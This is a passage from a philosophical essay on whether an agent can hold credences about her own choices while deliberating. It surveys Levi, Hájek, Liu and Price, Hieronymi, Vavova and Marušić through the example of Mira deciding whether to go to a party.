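Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain that Frank Ramsey's 1926 proposal to measure degrees of belief with gambles works only if the agent cannot simply choose the outcome. A bet on Mira's staying at home is, from her point of view, just an offer of money to stay at home. You can learn something about what she wants from her answer, but nothing about what she expects.

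Levi's version of the argument uses a bet on the act that Mira prefers. If a bet pays 5 when she goes to the party, she can buy it for any price up to 5, go as she would have anyway, and be no worse off. Her betting rate for going is therefore 1. Her rate for staying at home was 0.8 at the same stake, so the two rates add up to 1.8. But the probabilities of the two acts should add up to 1 if she must do exactly one of them.

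Rabinowicz accepts that these bets do not reveal a credence, but he does not conclude that Mira has none. He argues that you cannot translate probabilities into bets when the offer of a bet changes how likely the event is. Hájek illustrates this with falling asleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. But if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop sharply. He obviously had a credence before anyone mentioned the million dollars, even though this bet is a bad way to measure it.

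Hájek also notices that none of the argument's premises concern deliberation. Suppose someone offers Mira a bet that she will stay away from a party next year, and she has not begun to think about whether to go. She could buy the bet now and make sure she wins by staying away. If the argument worked, it would seem to show that she can have no credence about whether she will go to next year's party either. But Levi, for one, thought that people could have credences about their future choices.

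Spohn handled such cases differently. He imagined saying, "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter." In his view this expresses the belief that he is unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, not a probability for an act. The weather probably won't be warm, and nobody is likely to offer him a thousand marks to do it. Once he has to decide whether to wear them, the remark is out of place. This is a good account of what people mean when they expect to do whatever is best, but it works less well for someone like Mira, who may say that she will probably be too tired to go out even though she would enjoy herself if she did.

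Rabinowicz has a further objection to Levi's version. Suppose Mira pays 5 for the bet that pays 5 if she goes. At best she breaks even. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that she won't go, her expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so she should pay no more than 4.5. Her betting rate is then 0.9, which equals her credence that she will go. Rabinowicz's point is that being willing to buy the bet *and go* is different from being willing just to buy the bet.

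Levi answers that the offer of the bet gives Mira new options, since she can now go or stay, with or without taking the bet. If going and taking the bet is one of her options, she must believe that she will do it if she chooses to, which rules out the one-in-ten doubt. If she does have that doubt, she does not see going as fully under her control. She is then betting on herself as Jonas might bet on her, and Levi allows her a credence in that case because she is not deliberating about whether to go.

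This answer works if Mira doubts that she would carry out her choice. But on Tuesday evening she may trust herself to do whatever she chooses and not yet know what that will be. To work out a price for the bet, she would have to finish deciding or estimate how she will decide, and the dispute is about whether she can make such an estimate. Levi also says that he always meant the argument to depend on the assumption that credences are betting rates. Rabinowicz and Hájek reject that assumption, at least for a person's own acts. So the argument doesn't settle whether Mira could have a credence that her bets don't reveal, and Levi and Spohn need some other reason for thinking that she shouldn't have one.

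### What an option-credence would be for

Spohn's other argument is that an option-credence would not help Mira choose. Suppose that going to the party is worth 12 to her if her old friend is there and 2 if not, and that her friend has an 80% chance of being there if Mira goes. Going is then worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. Staying at home is worth 9, so Mira should go. This calculation depends on how likely her friend is to be there, but it would be the same whether Mira's own chance of going were 10% or 90%.

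Spohn concludes that theories of decision should not include probabilities for the agent's own acts. He thinks these theories describe the beliefs and desires that show up in people's choices and preferences, and agents' credences about their own acts would not show up in either. Levi adds that the purpose of credences is to work out which option is best, so a credence that cannot do that serves no purpose.

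Hájek denies that this is their only purpose, or even the main one. A credence measures how uncertain someone is, and Mira is certainly uncertain about Friday. He also borrows an argument from Edward Elliott. In the decision theory Spohn has in mind, how much you like or dislike events you cannot influence makes no difference to your choice. Mira may very much want a sunny weekend, and it would be silly to conclude that she doesn't just because this wish needn't affect whether she goes to the party. Mira would also have a use for an option-credence if Jonas's sister rang to ask how much food to buy.

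Some theories do give option-credences a role in choosing, including theories that describe deliberation as a process of revising them. The simplest is Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which gives a probability to every proposition, including those about what the agent will do. In that theory, the probability that Mira's friend will be there if Mira goes is the probability that they both go divided by the probability that Mira goes. If the probability that Mira goes doesn't exist, the division is impossible. Rabinowicz thinks that a supporter of the strong thesis can avoid this problem by letting Mira have the 80% credence without calculating it from anything else. Hájek, too, would rather treat such conditional credences as basic, so Jeffrey's theory is not his best evidence against Spohn.

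However, Spohn's view has an awkward consequence, which he pointed out himself. Suppose Mira thinks that her friend has an 80% chance of being at the party if Mira goes and a 40% chance if she doesn't. If Mira also had an overall credence of 0.6 that her friend will be there, you could work out her credence *p* that she will go herself:

0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.6, so *p* = 0.5.

To avoid this, Spohn says that Mira can have no overall credence about anything that depends on what she does. Hájek thinks this is too much to give up. He imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On Spohn's view, he can have no credence that she will worry until he has chosen. And if he expects to choose the same dinner next Tuesday as tonight, he can have no credence about next Tuesday's dinner until he has chosen tonight's.

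The thesis would also matter to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Game theorists often assume that all the players know that they are all rational. If a player can work out which moves are rational and knows that she is rational, she knows that she will not make any of the other moves. That conflicts with the weak thesis, since those moves are supposed to be among her options. Rabinowicz, following Frederic Schick, suggests that game theorists could usually use a weaker assumption, on which each player need only believe that the *other* players are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on.

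The uselessness argument is convincing about the calculation Mira does to compare going with staying. But it gives her no reason to lack a credence that she can use for other things.

### Acts you are sure you will not do

Levi also worried about option-credences because they would leave a rational person with nothing to choose between. He starts from Mira's betting rate of 1 for going, the act she prefers. If this rate is also her credence, she is certain that she will go. (Levi takes this to be full certainty, and not just a probability of 1, because she would pay the entire prize for the bet and not a tiny amount less.) But according to the weak thesis, an act that she is certain she will not do is not one of her options. Staying at home is therefore not an option, and going is the only one she has.

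The same thing happens when there are more options. If going for the evening and going for an hour were both worth 10 to Mira and staying at home were worth 9, she would be certain that she would go, though not for how long. In every case, the only options left are the ones a rational person could choose, so a theory of rational choice could never tell people to reject an option they have. Levi thinks such a theory should do this at least sometimes, and he concludes that a rational agent should not have option-credences that guide her bets. He admits that it isn't contradictory for Mira to think she has only one option, or, as people normally say, no choice.

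Hájek objects to several steps of this argument. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Mira knows that she sometimes stays at home when she would have been happier going out, and it would be unreasonable for her to ignore this. Even if she were certain that she would choose rationally, she might not know which choice was rational, since people deliberate to find that out. Until she has done so, she can be sure that she will do whatever is best and still regard both going and staying as possible. Levi could say he means an ideally rational agent, who sees at once what is best. But Hájek replies that such an agent would not need to deliberate, so we can't learn from her case whether deliberation leaves room for prediction.

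This reply is also relevant to the betting argument. Both arguments assume that Mira knows that going is worth 10 to her and staying at home 9. But on Tuesday evening she is still working out how much she would enjoy seeing her friend and how bad it would be to get up early. Once she has worked this out, she will have little left to deliberate about.

Hájek's other main objection is that you can be certain you will not do something and still be able to do it. At dinner he may be certain that he will order the red wine, but the white wine is still on the menu and he could order it. Levi, however, uses "available" to mean that the agent's beliefs leave the option possible. The ordinary use of "could" favours Hájek, since Mira can sensibly say "I could stay at home, but I won't" once she has decided to go. If staying at home is an act she could do and has good reason to reject, a theory of rational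 choice still applies to it, even though she is certain she will reject it.

Levi might reply that by then Mira has stopped deliberating, and that nobody can seriously deliberate about whether to do something while certain that they won't do it. That may be true, and it is why the weak thesis has had more supporters than the strong one. But it only gives Mira a reason not to be certain, which is compatible with her having a credence of 0.5.

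### The narrower thesis of Liu and Price

Hájek thinks that the strong thesis would make people's credences behave strangely. Mira could have a credence of 0.5 on Monday that she will go, no credence at all on Tuesday while she deliberates, and a high one on Wednesday when she has decided. The usual rule is to change your credences only when you get new evidence, and she may not have had any. Hájek also finds it odd that Jonas can have a credence about what Mira will do when Mira can't. She has better evidence than he does, because she knows her own record and can notice that she is starting to feel inclined to go.

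Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the thesis against these objections. (DARC is Hájek's abbreviation for the thesis that "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) They argue that gaps in people's credences are normal. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. A policeman would mislead people if he reported that she is 75% confident, and he could give no other number, because she hasn't yet settled on a view. The policeman may have a credence when she does not, but only because he hasn't heard about the new evidence.

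Liu and Price admit that this comparison isn't enough to make their case. Marple is responding to evidence, whereas Mira can make up her mind without any. And if Mira lacked a credence only because thinking takes time, or because she can't think about two things at once, she could get one from a phone that kept estimating what she was likely to do.

Liu and Price find a deeper reason in the work of the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you look out of the window rather than examine your own mind. Moran calls this transparency, because you look through the question about your belief to the question about the weather. It works only for your own current beliefs. To find out whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, or whether Jonas believes it, you need evidence about what you thought or what he thinks. Moran says the same is true of action.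 When Mira asks herself what she is going to do on Friday, she normally thinks about the party, her friend and the early start, and she learns what she is going to do by deciding. Liu and Price conclude that while she is answering the question this way, she cannot also answer it by studying herself.

They give the example of a bed and breakfast whose owner asks you each morning whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order toast tomorrow. If you say yes to the first question, you have ordered toast, and she can charge you for it even if you don't eat it. If you say yes to the second, you have only made a forecast. After your forecasts are wrong every day for a week, the owner loses patience and asks whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order toast today. The only way to answer the new second question is to decide whether you want toast, which she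 has already asked you to do.

Liu and Price rule out a "reflective, theoretical, evidence-based credence" about an act while the agent is deliberating about it. So while Mira is thinking about whether to go, she cannot use her record of attending five parties in ten as evidence of how likely she is to go. They do allow her to remember that her credence was 0.5 on Monday, and to have a credence about what she will do at some other time. She can even have a credence about Friday that comes from her deliberation, so that she becomes more confident of going as she starts to lean towards it.

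Because they allow this last kind of credence, Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. The philosopher James M. Joyce presents himself as an opponent of Levi. In his account, Mira's confidence that she will decide to go rises as going comes to look better, and she has decided once she is certain. These beliefs make themselves true, so she doesn't need evidence for them beforehand. Liu and Price reply that what Joyce calls a belief is what Ramsey would have called an intention that is still taking shape. Joyce agrees with Levi that it is a mistake to reason "I am likely to go, so I should go", and that someone deliberating may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. He and Levi differ mainly over whether to call Mira's leaning a credence.

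This seems right about Joyce and Levi, but less so about Hájek. He thinks Mira can keep a credence based on her record while she deliberates, because you can have a credence without paying attention to it. Liu and Price say this is beside the point, and compare such a credence to a record of what an airport arrivals board showed before it began to update. Nobody should rely on the old arrival time once the board has started to change. But Mira has learned nothing that makes her record a worse guide to what she will do. If Jonas's sister rang while she was deliberating, Mira could tell her "I go to about half of these things", and the sister could sensibly rely on that.

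Liu and Price could reply that Mira stops deliberating while she answers the phone. That would save their thesis but make it very modest, because a decision about Friday's party can stay open for days, and Mira will spend only a small part of that time thinking about whether to go.

### Whether "I might" reports an open decision

Suppose Jonas rings on Tuesday evening, while Mira is deliberating, and asks whether she is coming. "I might," she says. If Liu and Price are right, and she is still deciding as she speaks, she is not giving him an estimate based on her record. She is more likely to be telling him that she hasn't decided, or that she is leaning towards going. Their thesis therefore gives some support to the open-decision reading. It also explains why, if Jonas then asks how likely she is to come, Mira may only be able to say, "I don't know, I'm still thinking about it." Like the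 guest whose landlady asks whether he expects to order toast today, she has to go back to making the decision.

But the support is limited to what Mira says while she is deliberating, and Jonas usually can't tell whether she is. She may not have started thinking about it when he first invited her on Monday, in which case her "I might" could be a forecast even if Liu and Price are right. Their thesis also doesn't explain what "might" means. On the standard account, for example, "I might go" can be true even if Mira has no credence about whether she will go.

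Levi's weak thesis is more closely connected with "might". If all of Mira's options must remain serious possibilities for her while she deliberates, she can truly say both "I might go" and "I might stay at home" until she decides. This would explain why undecided people say "might" so naturally. However, Mira can also truly say both after she has decided to go, if she is worried about the trams.

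Jonas may learn less than he hopes if he presses her for a number. If she says "fifty-fifty," she could mean that she goes to about half of the parties he invites her to, which would help his sister plan the food. Or she could mean that the reasons for going and for staying at home seem about equally good to her. That balance might change within the hour, although some philosophers think it can also be the basis of a forecast.

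## The view that you can forecast a choice while making it

On Tuesday evening, while Mira is still deliberating, she can tell that she is more likely to go to the party than to go and stay until midnight. Hájek makes the same point about choosing a drink with dinner. Before choosing, you can judge that you are more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to have both than to drink a shot of petrol, even if petrol is on the menu. If people can make such comparisons while they deliberate, he doesn't see why they can't also have credences about what they will choose.

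These credences can change before the person has decided. In another of his examples, you are weighing job offers from two universities when the dean at one raises the salary by $10,000. It is natural to think that you are now more likely to take that job, although you are still deliberating. Liu and Price could accept this example, because they allow a credence that comes from deliberation itself, and the higher salary may simply have made you lean towards the job.

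Another of Hájek's cases is harder for them. Suppose Jonas describes a guest to Mira without naming her. The guest has come to five parties in ten, would like to see an old friend, and has to be at work early the next day. Mira puts the chance that this guest will come at 0.5. Then Jonas tells her that she is the guest. It would be odd if her credence vanished. Liu and Price answer, as they do about her record, that she can't rely on the estimate while she is deliberating, although learning who the guest is doesn't make 0.5 less accurate.

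### What an option-credence can do

If the main role of a credence is to record uncertainty, as Hájek replied to Spohn, an option-credence can be useful outside the choice it is about, for example in planning. Suppose Mira is in a supermarket on Tuesday, still undecided about the party, and wonders whether to buy dinner for Friday. The food costs 4 and will spoil if she goes out. If she doesn't buy it and then stays at home, she will have to spend 7 on a takeaway. With a credence of 0.5 that she will stay at home, her expected cost if she buys nothing is 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so she should not buy the food. With a credence of 0.8, the expected cost is 5.6, so she should buy it. She could avoid the calculation by deciding about the party now, but she may want to wait until she knows whether her friend is coming.

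People also plan around how they expect to behave later. White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), gives the example of phoning your mother on Mother's Day. Calling would be nice only if you were kind to her, and your past conversations suggest that you would say something hurtful, which gives you a reason not to call. Levi could accept this case because you are deciding whether to call but forecasting what you would say on the phone. Mira's forecast in the supermarket is harder for him to accept because it is about the choice she has yet to make.

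Hájek also thinks that an option-credence can affect which option is best, which Spohn denied. Hájek points to causal decision theory, on which an act's value depends on what it would bring about, not on what it is merely a sign of. Suppose again that going is worth 12 to Mira if her old friend is there and 2 if not, and that staying at home is worth 9. She and her friend think alike, so Mira puts the chance that her friend will be there at 80% if she goes and 40% if she doesn't. Neither of them influences the other, so under causal decision theory Mira should use her overall credence that her friend will be there. If *p* is her credence that she will go, this is 0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.4*p*.

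| Mira's credence that she will go | Her credence that her friend will be there | Value of going | Value of staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 9.6 | 9 |

So Mira should stay at home if her credence that she will go is 0.5, and go if it is 0.9. Under Jeffrey's theory, she should instead use the 80% figure, which makes going worth 10 whatever her credence is. Spohn could insist that Mira should have no overall credence about her friend, but then she could not use causal decision theory to decide what to do. Hájek is cautious in claiming that causal decision theory needs credences about which option the agent will choose, and not every causal decision theorist agrees.

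The philosopher Brian Skyrms built a model of deliberation in which an agent repeatedly revises her option-credences. At each step, she works out what each option is worth and raises her credence in any option worth more than the average she currently expects. If Mira starts with a credence of 0.5 that she will go, going is worth 8 and staying is worth 9, so the average is 8.5 and she becomes more confident that she will stay. She then thinks her friend is less likely to come, which makes going look even worse. If she starts at 0.9, she becomes more and more confident that she will go. She has decided when her credence in one option is virtually 1. Frank Arntzenius, who developed a similar theory, allows deliberation to end at a credence in between. If Mira starts at exactly 0.75, both options are worth 9 and she has no reason to revise her credence.

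Liu and Price could say that most of these credences are leanings rather than forecasts, since they change with how good the options look. But Mira also needs a credence to start from, and her record is an obvious source. She is using her own likely choice as evidence of what her friend will do, which doesn't commit her to the bad argument that she should go because she is likely to go.

Hájek's examples from game theory are less convincing. Suppose Mira and Petra both want to go to the party, but one of them has to look after Petra's son, so they agree to toss a coin. Each of them does best to follow the result as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium and assume that each player knows the probabilities of everyone's acts, including her own. Before the toss, Mira's credence that she will go is 0.5. But she has already decided to follow the result, so she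 isn't deliberating whether to go. Vavova makes this objection in *Deliberation and prediction* to a similar case of Hájek's, in which someone tosses a coin to choose between two equally good options.

Game theorists also use "trembling hand" models, in which every player allows for a small chance that she will do something by mistake. Mira might mean to accept an online invitation but press "decline". She can have a credence that she will slip this way, but that is not a credence about what she will choose.

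### Certainty before a decision

Hájek also argues that you should generally adopt the probabilities of people you regard as experts. If you trust a meteorologist who says there is a 70% chance of rain, your own credence in rain should be 0.7. He thinks the same applies when an expert forecasts your choice and you hear the forecast while you are still deliberating.

Hieronymi takes this idea further, arguing that you can be certain of what you will choose because someone else has told you. Philosophers writing about self-prediction usually discuss people who expect to choose badly, such as Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review he ought to. Hieronymi begins with what she calls happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they think they should do. You might be certain that you will take a job or marry your partner because you know what you care about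 and which reasons you will find convincing.

Her argument depends on distinguishing an outcome that is certain from one that is impervious to your efforts, meaning that nothing you decide will affect it. It is unreasonable to deliberate about whether to die someday, because you will die whatever you decide. The reasonable response is to accept this and plan around it, which she calls taking the fatalistic attitude. The same attitude makes sense for the genetic condition with the 30% risk, even though that outcome is uncertain.

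| | Impervious to your decisions | Depends on your decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain** | Dying someday | Adopting a child, when you trust a friend's forecast that you will |
| **Uncertain** | The genetic condition | Mira's going to the party, on Tuesday |

You are certain that you will adopt a child because you are certain that you will decide to. You still have to make that decision, so it would be a mistake to be fatalistic and just wait for a child to arrive.

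An opponent could object that you are certain only because you have already decided. If you are certain that you will take a job, this may be because you have considered the reasons and made up your mind. Philosophers call such knowledge of your own actions practical knowledge, and it doesn't come from evidence about what you are likely to do. The opponent has a different answer for decisions that depend on later ones. Suppose you are deciding whether to testify in court, and you are sure that you would tell the truth on the stand. You are then certain only that you will tell the truth if you decide to testify, not that you will testify.

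Hieronymi concedes part of this. Your best friend may predict that you will take the job because she knows how you will respond to the salary and the work. If you try to predict it by thinking about the salary and the work yourself, you may end up making the decision. So Hieronymi needs an example in which your confidence comes from something other than thinking about the reasons for the choice.

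The adoption is her example. You trust your friend's forecast and tell her, "Yes, I know I will," although you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. As you think about it, you gradually come to see them that way. If confidence and deliberation were incompatible, you would have to stop believing your friend to decide. It seems more likely that your trust in her forecast would grow, because you would notice how well she had understood you.

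The opponent might suspect that "Yes, I know I will" already expresses a decision. You could check by asking what would happen if your friend admitted that she had only been trying to encourage you. Your confidence should fall if it came from what she told you, but if you had decided to adopt, you would probably still intend to. Checking whether you had started making plans would not be enough. As Hieronymi recognises, you might trust the forecast enough to look for a bigger flat while still weighing whether to adopt.

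In her second, more fanciful example, you pay the neuroscientists to make you decide to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning, while they are not controlling your thoughts, you decide to stay on the couch. You are still confident that they will change your mind, and at 7:30 you think, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk." The opponent can't easily say that you had already decided to go, since you had just decided not to. But it is less clear that this decision is up to you. You will walk only if you decide to, but nothing you think beforehand affects whether you will decide to. The adoption example doesn't have this problem, because your friend expects your own thinking about the reasons to persuade you.

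Levi would say that you can't be deliberating about the adoption if you fully believe you will go through with it, because not adopting would no longer be one of your options. This view assumes that you must regard your future as open to make a decision about it, and that you can't regard it as both open and certain. Hieronymi replies that your future needs to be open only in the sense that it depends on your decision. A decision also has two possible answers, yes and no, but you can give one without seriously imagining what would happen if you gave the other. You can settle whether twice two is four without imagining that it isn't, and she can decide to reassure her child without imagining a future in which she doesn't. The child example is more convincing, since nobody's decision affects what twice two is.

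How much Hieronymi's adoption example proves depends on how certain you are that you will adopt. If your friend's forecast gives you a credence of 0.95, the example contradicts the strong thesis, on which you can have no credence at all, but not Levi's weak thesis, which excludes only full certainty. The example refutes the weak thesis only if you are fully certain. People rarely trust a friend that completely, so readers who find the example natural may be imagining someone who is only very confident.

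Liu and Price discuss a case like the friend's forecast, in which a phone in your pocket predicts whether you will order toast. They say the prediction is not part of your deliberation, because the phone does not share responsibility for your decision. Your friend doesn't share responsibility for the adoption either. But if you believe her, you now have a belief about what you will do, even though she worked it out. Liu and Price could allow you to keep this belief as long as you don't use it to decide whether to adopt. Hieronymi can agree, since she also thinks you have to base the decision on practical reasons.

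### Vavova's puzzle

Most of Hájek's examples are easy choices, such as which wine to order. Vavova argues that he therefore misses the puzzle that makes the opposing view attractive, which is about things that are hard to do. She argues that he also misses the best version of that view, which she takes from the philosopher Berislav Marušić.

She imagines considering whether to run a marathon. She would have to train for months, and she has kept only about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will keep this one, she is going against her evidence, which seems irrational. If she accepts that she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she could sincerely resolve to run. The only alternative seems to be never to make decisions about difficult things, and people could not live like that. They would never promise to stay with someone for life or resolve to stop smoking.

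Vavova thinks the puzzle is urgent for people from groups underrepresented in a profession. She cites an estimate that women hold 16.6% of full-time jobs in philosophy, and says that women are more likely than men to leave the subject at each stage. A teacher could tell a female student to give up now, lie to her about her chances, or advise her to ignore the evidence, but Vavova finds all three options unacceptable.

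To solve the puzzle, she compares the marathon with one that has a lottery for places. Suppose she always keeps her exercise resolutions but has only a 30% chance of winning a place. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on her running as in the first case. However, she can decide to keep training, but she can't decide to win the lottery. If she treats her record like the lottery odds, she treats something that is up to her as if it were not, and she may give up as a result.

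Vavova thinks that people should still use evidence such as her record to judge how difficult something is and how to go about it. A smoker who ignores how hard it is to quit may try to do it without help during a stressful month, and fail. Vavova thinks that deliberation "complicates" prediction, and she suggests two ways it could do so. One is that her credence that she will keep training should be higher than 30%, because statistics about a free agent's decisions do not constrain her as lottery odds do. The other is that she should hold the 30% estimate less firmly than she would for a lottery.

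The first suggestion could leave most people who followed it too optimistic. If a thousand people with the same record all became more confident for this reason, they might still keep only about 30% of their resolutions. The second is more plausible, because past resolutions may be a poor guide to this one if the runner prepares differently, for example by joining a training group.

Hieronymi's distinction also helps explain how the two marathons differ. Even if the runner's credence is 0.3 in both cases, her efforts can affect whether she keeps training but not the result of the lottery. So she can use her record to predict that she will probably give up without thinking that the matter is beyond her control, just as you can trust your friend's forecast about the adoption without thinking that it is beyond yours. This counts against Vavova's claim that you deny your agency if you treat your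 own act purely as something to predict.

The happy cases don't solve the runner's puzzle. In those cases, the evidence and the practical reasons point to the same act, whereas the runner has good reasons to run and good evidence that she won't. Hieronymi thinks that the runner's record can show her how difficult the training will be and also give her grounds for a prediction. But Hieronymi acknowledges that she may still need to answer Marušić's version of the problem. It remains unclear how the runner can sincerely resolve to run if she accepts the prediction.

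The puzzle remains even if the runner will probably succeed. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, suppose that you decide to join a training group, which gives you an 80% chance of running the marathon. You could then say, "I will run the marathon, though there is a 20% chance that I won't." They find this incoherent and conclude that you should use the evidence to decide whether the race is worth the effort and how to prepare for it, not treat it as grounds for a forecast. If you are likely to lose heart, for instance, you could spend the week before the race watching films like *Chariots of Fire*.

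This is good advice for the runner, but she may also have to tell other people what to expect. If a friend who is thinking of buying a plane ticket to watch her asks how likely she is to run, "80%" is more helpful than "I will." Whether she can say "80%" and still intend to run depends on how closely intending to do something is tied to believing you will do it.

### "I haven't decided, but I'll almost certainly go"

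Going to a party is much easier than running a marathon, so Mira can usually say how likely she is to go without undermining a resolution. Suppose her old friend confirms on Tuesday evening that she is coming. Jonas rings Mira to tell her, and reminds her that she has never missed a party this friend came to. Mira replies, "I haven't decided, but I'll almost certainly go."

In the first part of her reply, Mira says that her decision is open, since she is still weighing her friend against the early start. The second part is a forecast based on what Jonas has just told her. By itself, the forecast would be as ambiguous as "I'll probably go", but "I haven't decided" makes it clear that she isn't just allowing for trouble with the trams. Either part could be wrong without the other being wrong. Mira may have already made up her mind without admitting it, or Jonas may have forgotten a party that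 she missed.

Liu and Price think something is wrong with a similar sentence, in which a speaker says that she believes to some degree that she will do something and that she is making up her mind "as we speak". She seems to take back the first claim by making the second. Mira's reply sounds more natural, perhaps because she can say "I haven't decided" without being in the middle of deciding. She may have stopped thinking about her reasons when the phone rang. Her forecast also comes from Jonas's information about her, so she can give it without first working out what to do.

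"I haven't decided, but I'll go" would be much odder, because a plain "I'll go" normally expresses an intention, and Mira has just said she doesn't have one. By adding "almost certainly", she makes it clear that she is forecasting. She could also say "I haven't decided, but I know I'll go", which is close to what Hieronymi's adoptive parent says to her friend. She would then sound as if she were admitting something about herself.

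Jonas can tell his sister to expect Mira and still try to persuade Mira. If Mira stays at home on Friday, her forecast will have been wrong and his sister may have cooked too much. But he can't complain that Mira went back on a decision, because she told him she hadn't made one.

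## Whether you can intend to do something and doubt that you will

Mira has decided to go to the party. Jonas asks whether he can count on her, and she hesitates. Of the last ten parties, she decided to go to seven but went to only five, because twice she was tired and stayed home. If she says "I will go", she seems to claim more than her record supports. "I'll probably go" is more cautious, but Jonas may then wonder whether she has really decided.

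Some philosophers think Mira must believe she will go, because she has decided to. Others think she can decide to go and still doubt that she will.

### Intentions as beliefs

Marušić and Schwenkler defend the strongest form of the first view, what they call strong cognitivism, on which Mira's intention to go simply is a belief that she will go, held on practical grounds. Other philosophers make the weaker claim that intending to do something requires or includes such a belief. H. P. Grice took a view of this kind in *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971), although Lennertz notes that Grice wrote about accepting, rather than believing, that you will do something.

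It is normally a mistake to believe something because it would be good. Sunshine would be good for a picnic, but that is no reason to believe the sun will shine. Marušić and Schwenkler reply with Velleman's distinction between accepting something so as to reflect the truth and accepting it so as to create the truth. A belief about the weather should reflect what will happen anyway. Mira, however, is going to make it true that she goes, so she can base her belief that she will go on what makes going worthwhile. On their view, she still can't base it on the benefits of having the belief, such as being cheered up by it.

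They also have to explain why only some of Mira's beliefs about her future are intentions. She believes she will go to the party and will be tired at work on Saturday as a result, but she doesn't intend to be tired. In their own example, a woman flies to Paris and foresees that her flight will contribute to global warming. They reply that the two kinds of belief have different grounds. Mira's belief that she will be tired is based on evidence of what late nights do to her, while her belief that she will go is based on seeing a point in going.

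One of Marušić and Schwenkler's main arguments is that "I will go" expresses both an intention and a belief. They infer that the two states are the same, because assertion is, in their words, "the face of belief", and people normally express an intention by asserting what they will do. They compare "I intend to go" with "I believe that it is raining", which sounds less sure than "It is raining". A man whose mind is fully made up about going to Peter's party says "I will go", because "I intend to go" would suggest that he may not get there.

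The philosopher Donald Davidson had already suggested another explanation. A man who sincerely says "I will do it" may have to believe that he will, but perhaps only because he has said so, not because he intends to do it. Marušić and Schwenkler object that people could then never express an intention, only a belief. However, people express many things indirectly. If you say "It's cold in here" to someone standing by an open window, you express a belief about the temperature and also a wish for them to close it. Expressing the wish this way doesn't make it a belief. "I will go" could likewise express a belief directly and an intention indirectly, as Lennertz thinks it does.

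Marušić and Schwenkler also argue from planning. They find it puzzling that a woman who intends to go to Paris would book a bike tour to Versailles unless she believes she will be in Paris. But people also plan around things they think are only likely, and they choose tickets they can cancel. Marušić and Schwenkler admit that Bratman's theory can explain the role of intentions in planning without treating them as beliefs, and they claim only that their own explanation is simpler.

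### The smoker

The view is hardest to accept when you have good evidence that you will fail. Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, imagines someone who decides to quit smoking. He throws away his cigarettes, tells his family that he won't smoke any more, and moves his dinner reservation to the non-smoking section. But he has read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers tried several times, often as many as eight to ten, before quitting for good. His will is about as strong as other people's, and he has no special reason to expect to do better.

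Like Vavova's marathon runner, the smoker must either go against his evidence or doubt his own resolution. His doctor should expect him to smoke again. If he agrees with her, he can only say, "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail." Marušić thinks this shows a lack of seriousness, because he holds that a decision is serious only if the person believes he will carry it out.

The problem also arises when success is more likely than failure. If your train has a 66% chance of being on time, simply believing that it will be goes beyond your evidence. Mira carried out five of her seven decisions to go to Jonas's parties (about 71%), so she has a milder form of the smoker's problem.

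People often suggest to Marušić that the smoker should decide only to *try* to quit. He replies that trying is as hard as quitting if it means not smoking even when the smoker badly wants to. But if the smoker can light a cigarette whenever he really feels like one and still count as trying, he has decided almost nothing. In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef (2015) defend a similar suggestion about promises, arguing that when responsible people recognise a significant chance that they won't succeed, they typically promise only to try. This is good advice for a smoker whose family will rely on what he says, since by saying "I'll try" he warns them that he may fail. But he still has to work out what to believe about his own chances while he is trying.

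The smoker might instead claim that he has practical knowledge that he will quit, because he has decided to. Marušić replies that other knowledge that doesn't rest on evidence can still be challenged. You can work out a sum on paper and know the answer without any evidence that you are good at arithmetic. But if someone equally good gets a different result, you no longer know the answer, even if yours was right. In the same way, the smoker's evidence that he is likely to fail keeps him from knowing that he will quit.

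Marušić also considers whether the smoker could treat his success as a planning assumption without believing in it. You might doubt that your friend Caitlin can come to dinner but plan on the assumption that she will, setting a place for her and cooking enough food. You still couldn't sincerely tell your son that she will be there.

Marušić answers that the smoker may believe he will quit, as long as it is reasonable for him to decide to. If quitting is up to him, he should settle the question by deciding, and his belief should meet the standards for good decisions, not for good predictions. His doctor can't settle it that way, so she should go by the statistics. The two can therefore reasonably hold different beliefs on the same evidence.

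This answer works only if quitting is up to the smoker even though he will probably fail. Marušić defines something as up to you if you could fail to do it only by ceasing to try. Winning a lottery is not up to you in this sense, but quitting is, if the smoker will smoke again only by giving up the attempt. Marušić supports this by pointing out that people can have a duty to be faithful or truthful even when they find it very hard, which suggests that a difficult act can still be in their power.

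In a later article, *Promising against the Evidence*, Marušić (2013) puts the claim more cautiously, arguing that practical reasons "partly determine" whether it is rational to believe that you will do something that is up to you. In his book *Evidence and agency*, he adds that the act has to be important to you. The smoker presumably meets this condition because he wants to protect his health, but someone who gives up sugar on a whim might not.

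The main objection is that the smoker still believes something against his evidence. Marušić accepts this and describes his answer as "highly unorthodox". The belief causes difficulty because the smoker will also use it in other decisions. Suppose that about 30% of people in his position manage to quit for a year. A landlord offers him a flat that would save him 600 over the year, but he would lose a deposit of 2,000 if he smoked in it. If he relies on the belief that he won't smoke, he expects to gain 600. If he uses the statistics, his expected loss on the deposit is 0.7 × 2,000 = 1,400, which is more than the 600 he would save, so he should refuse.

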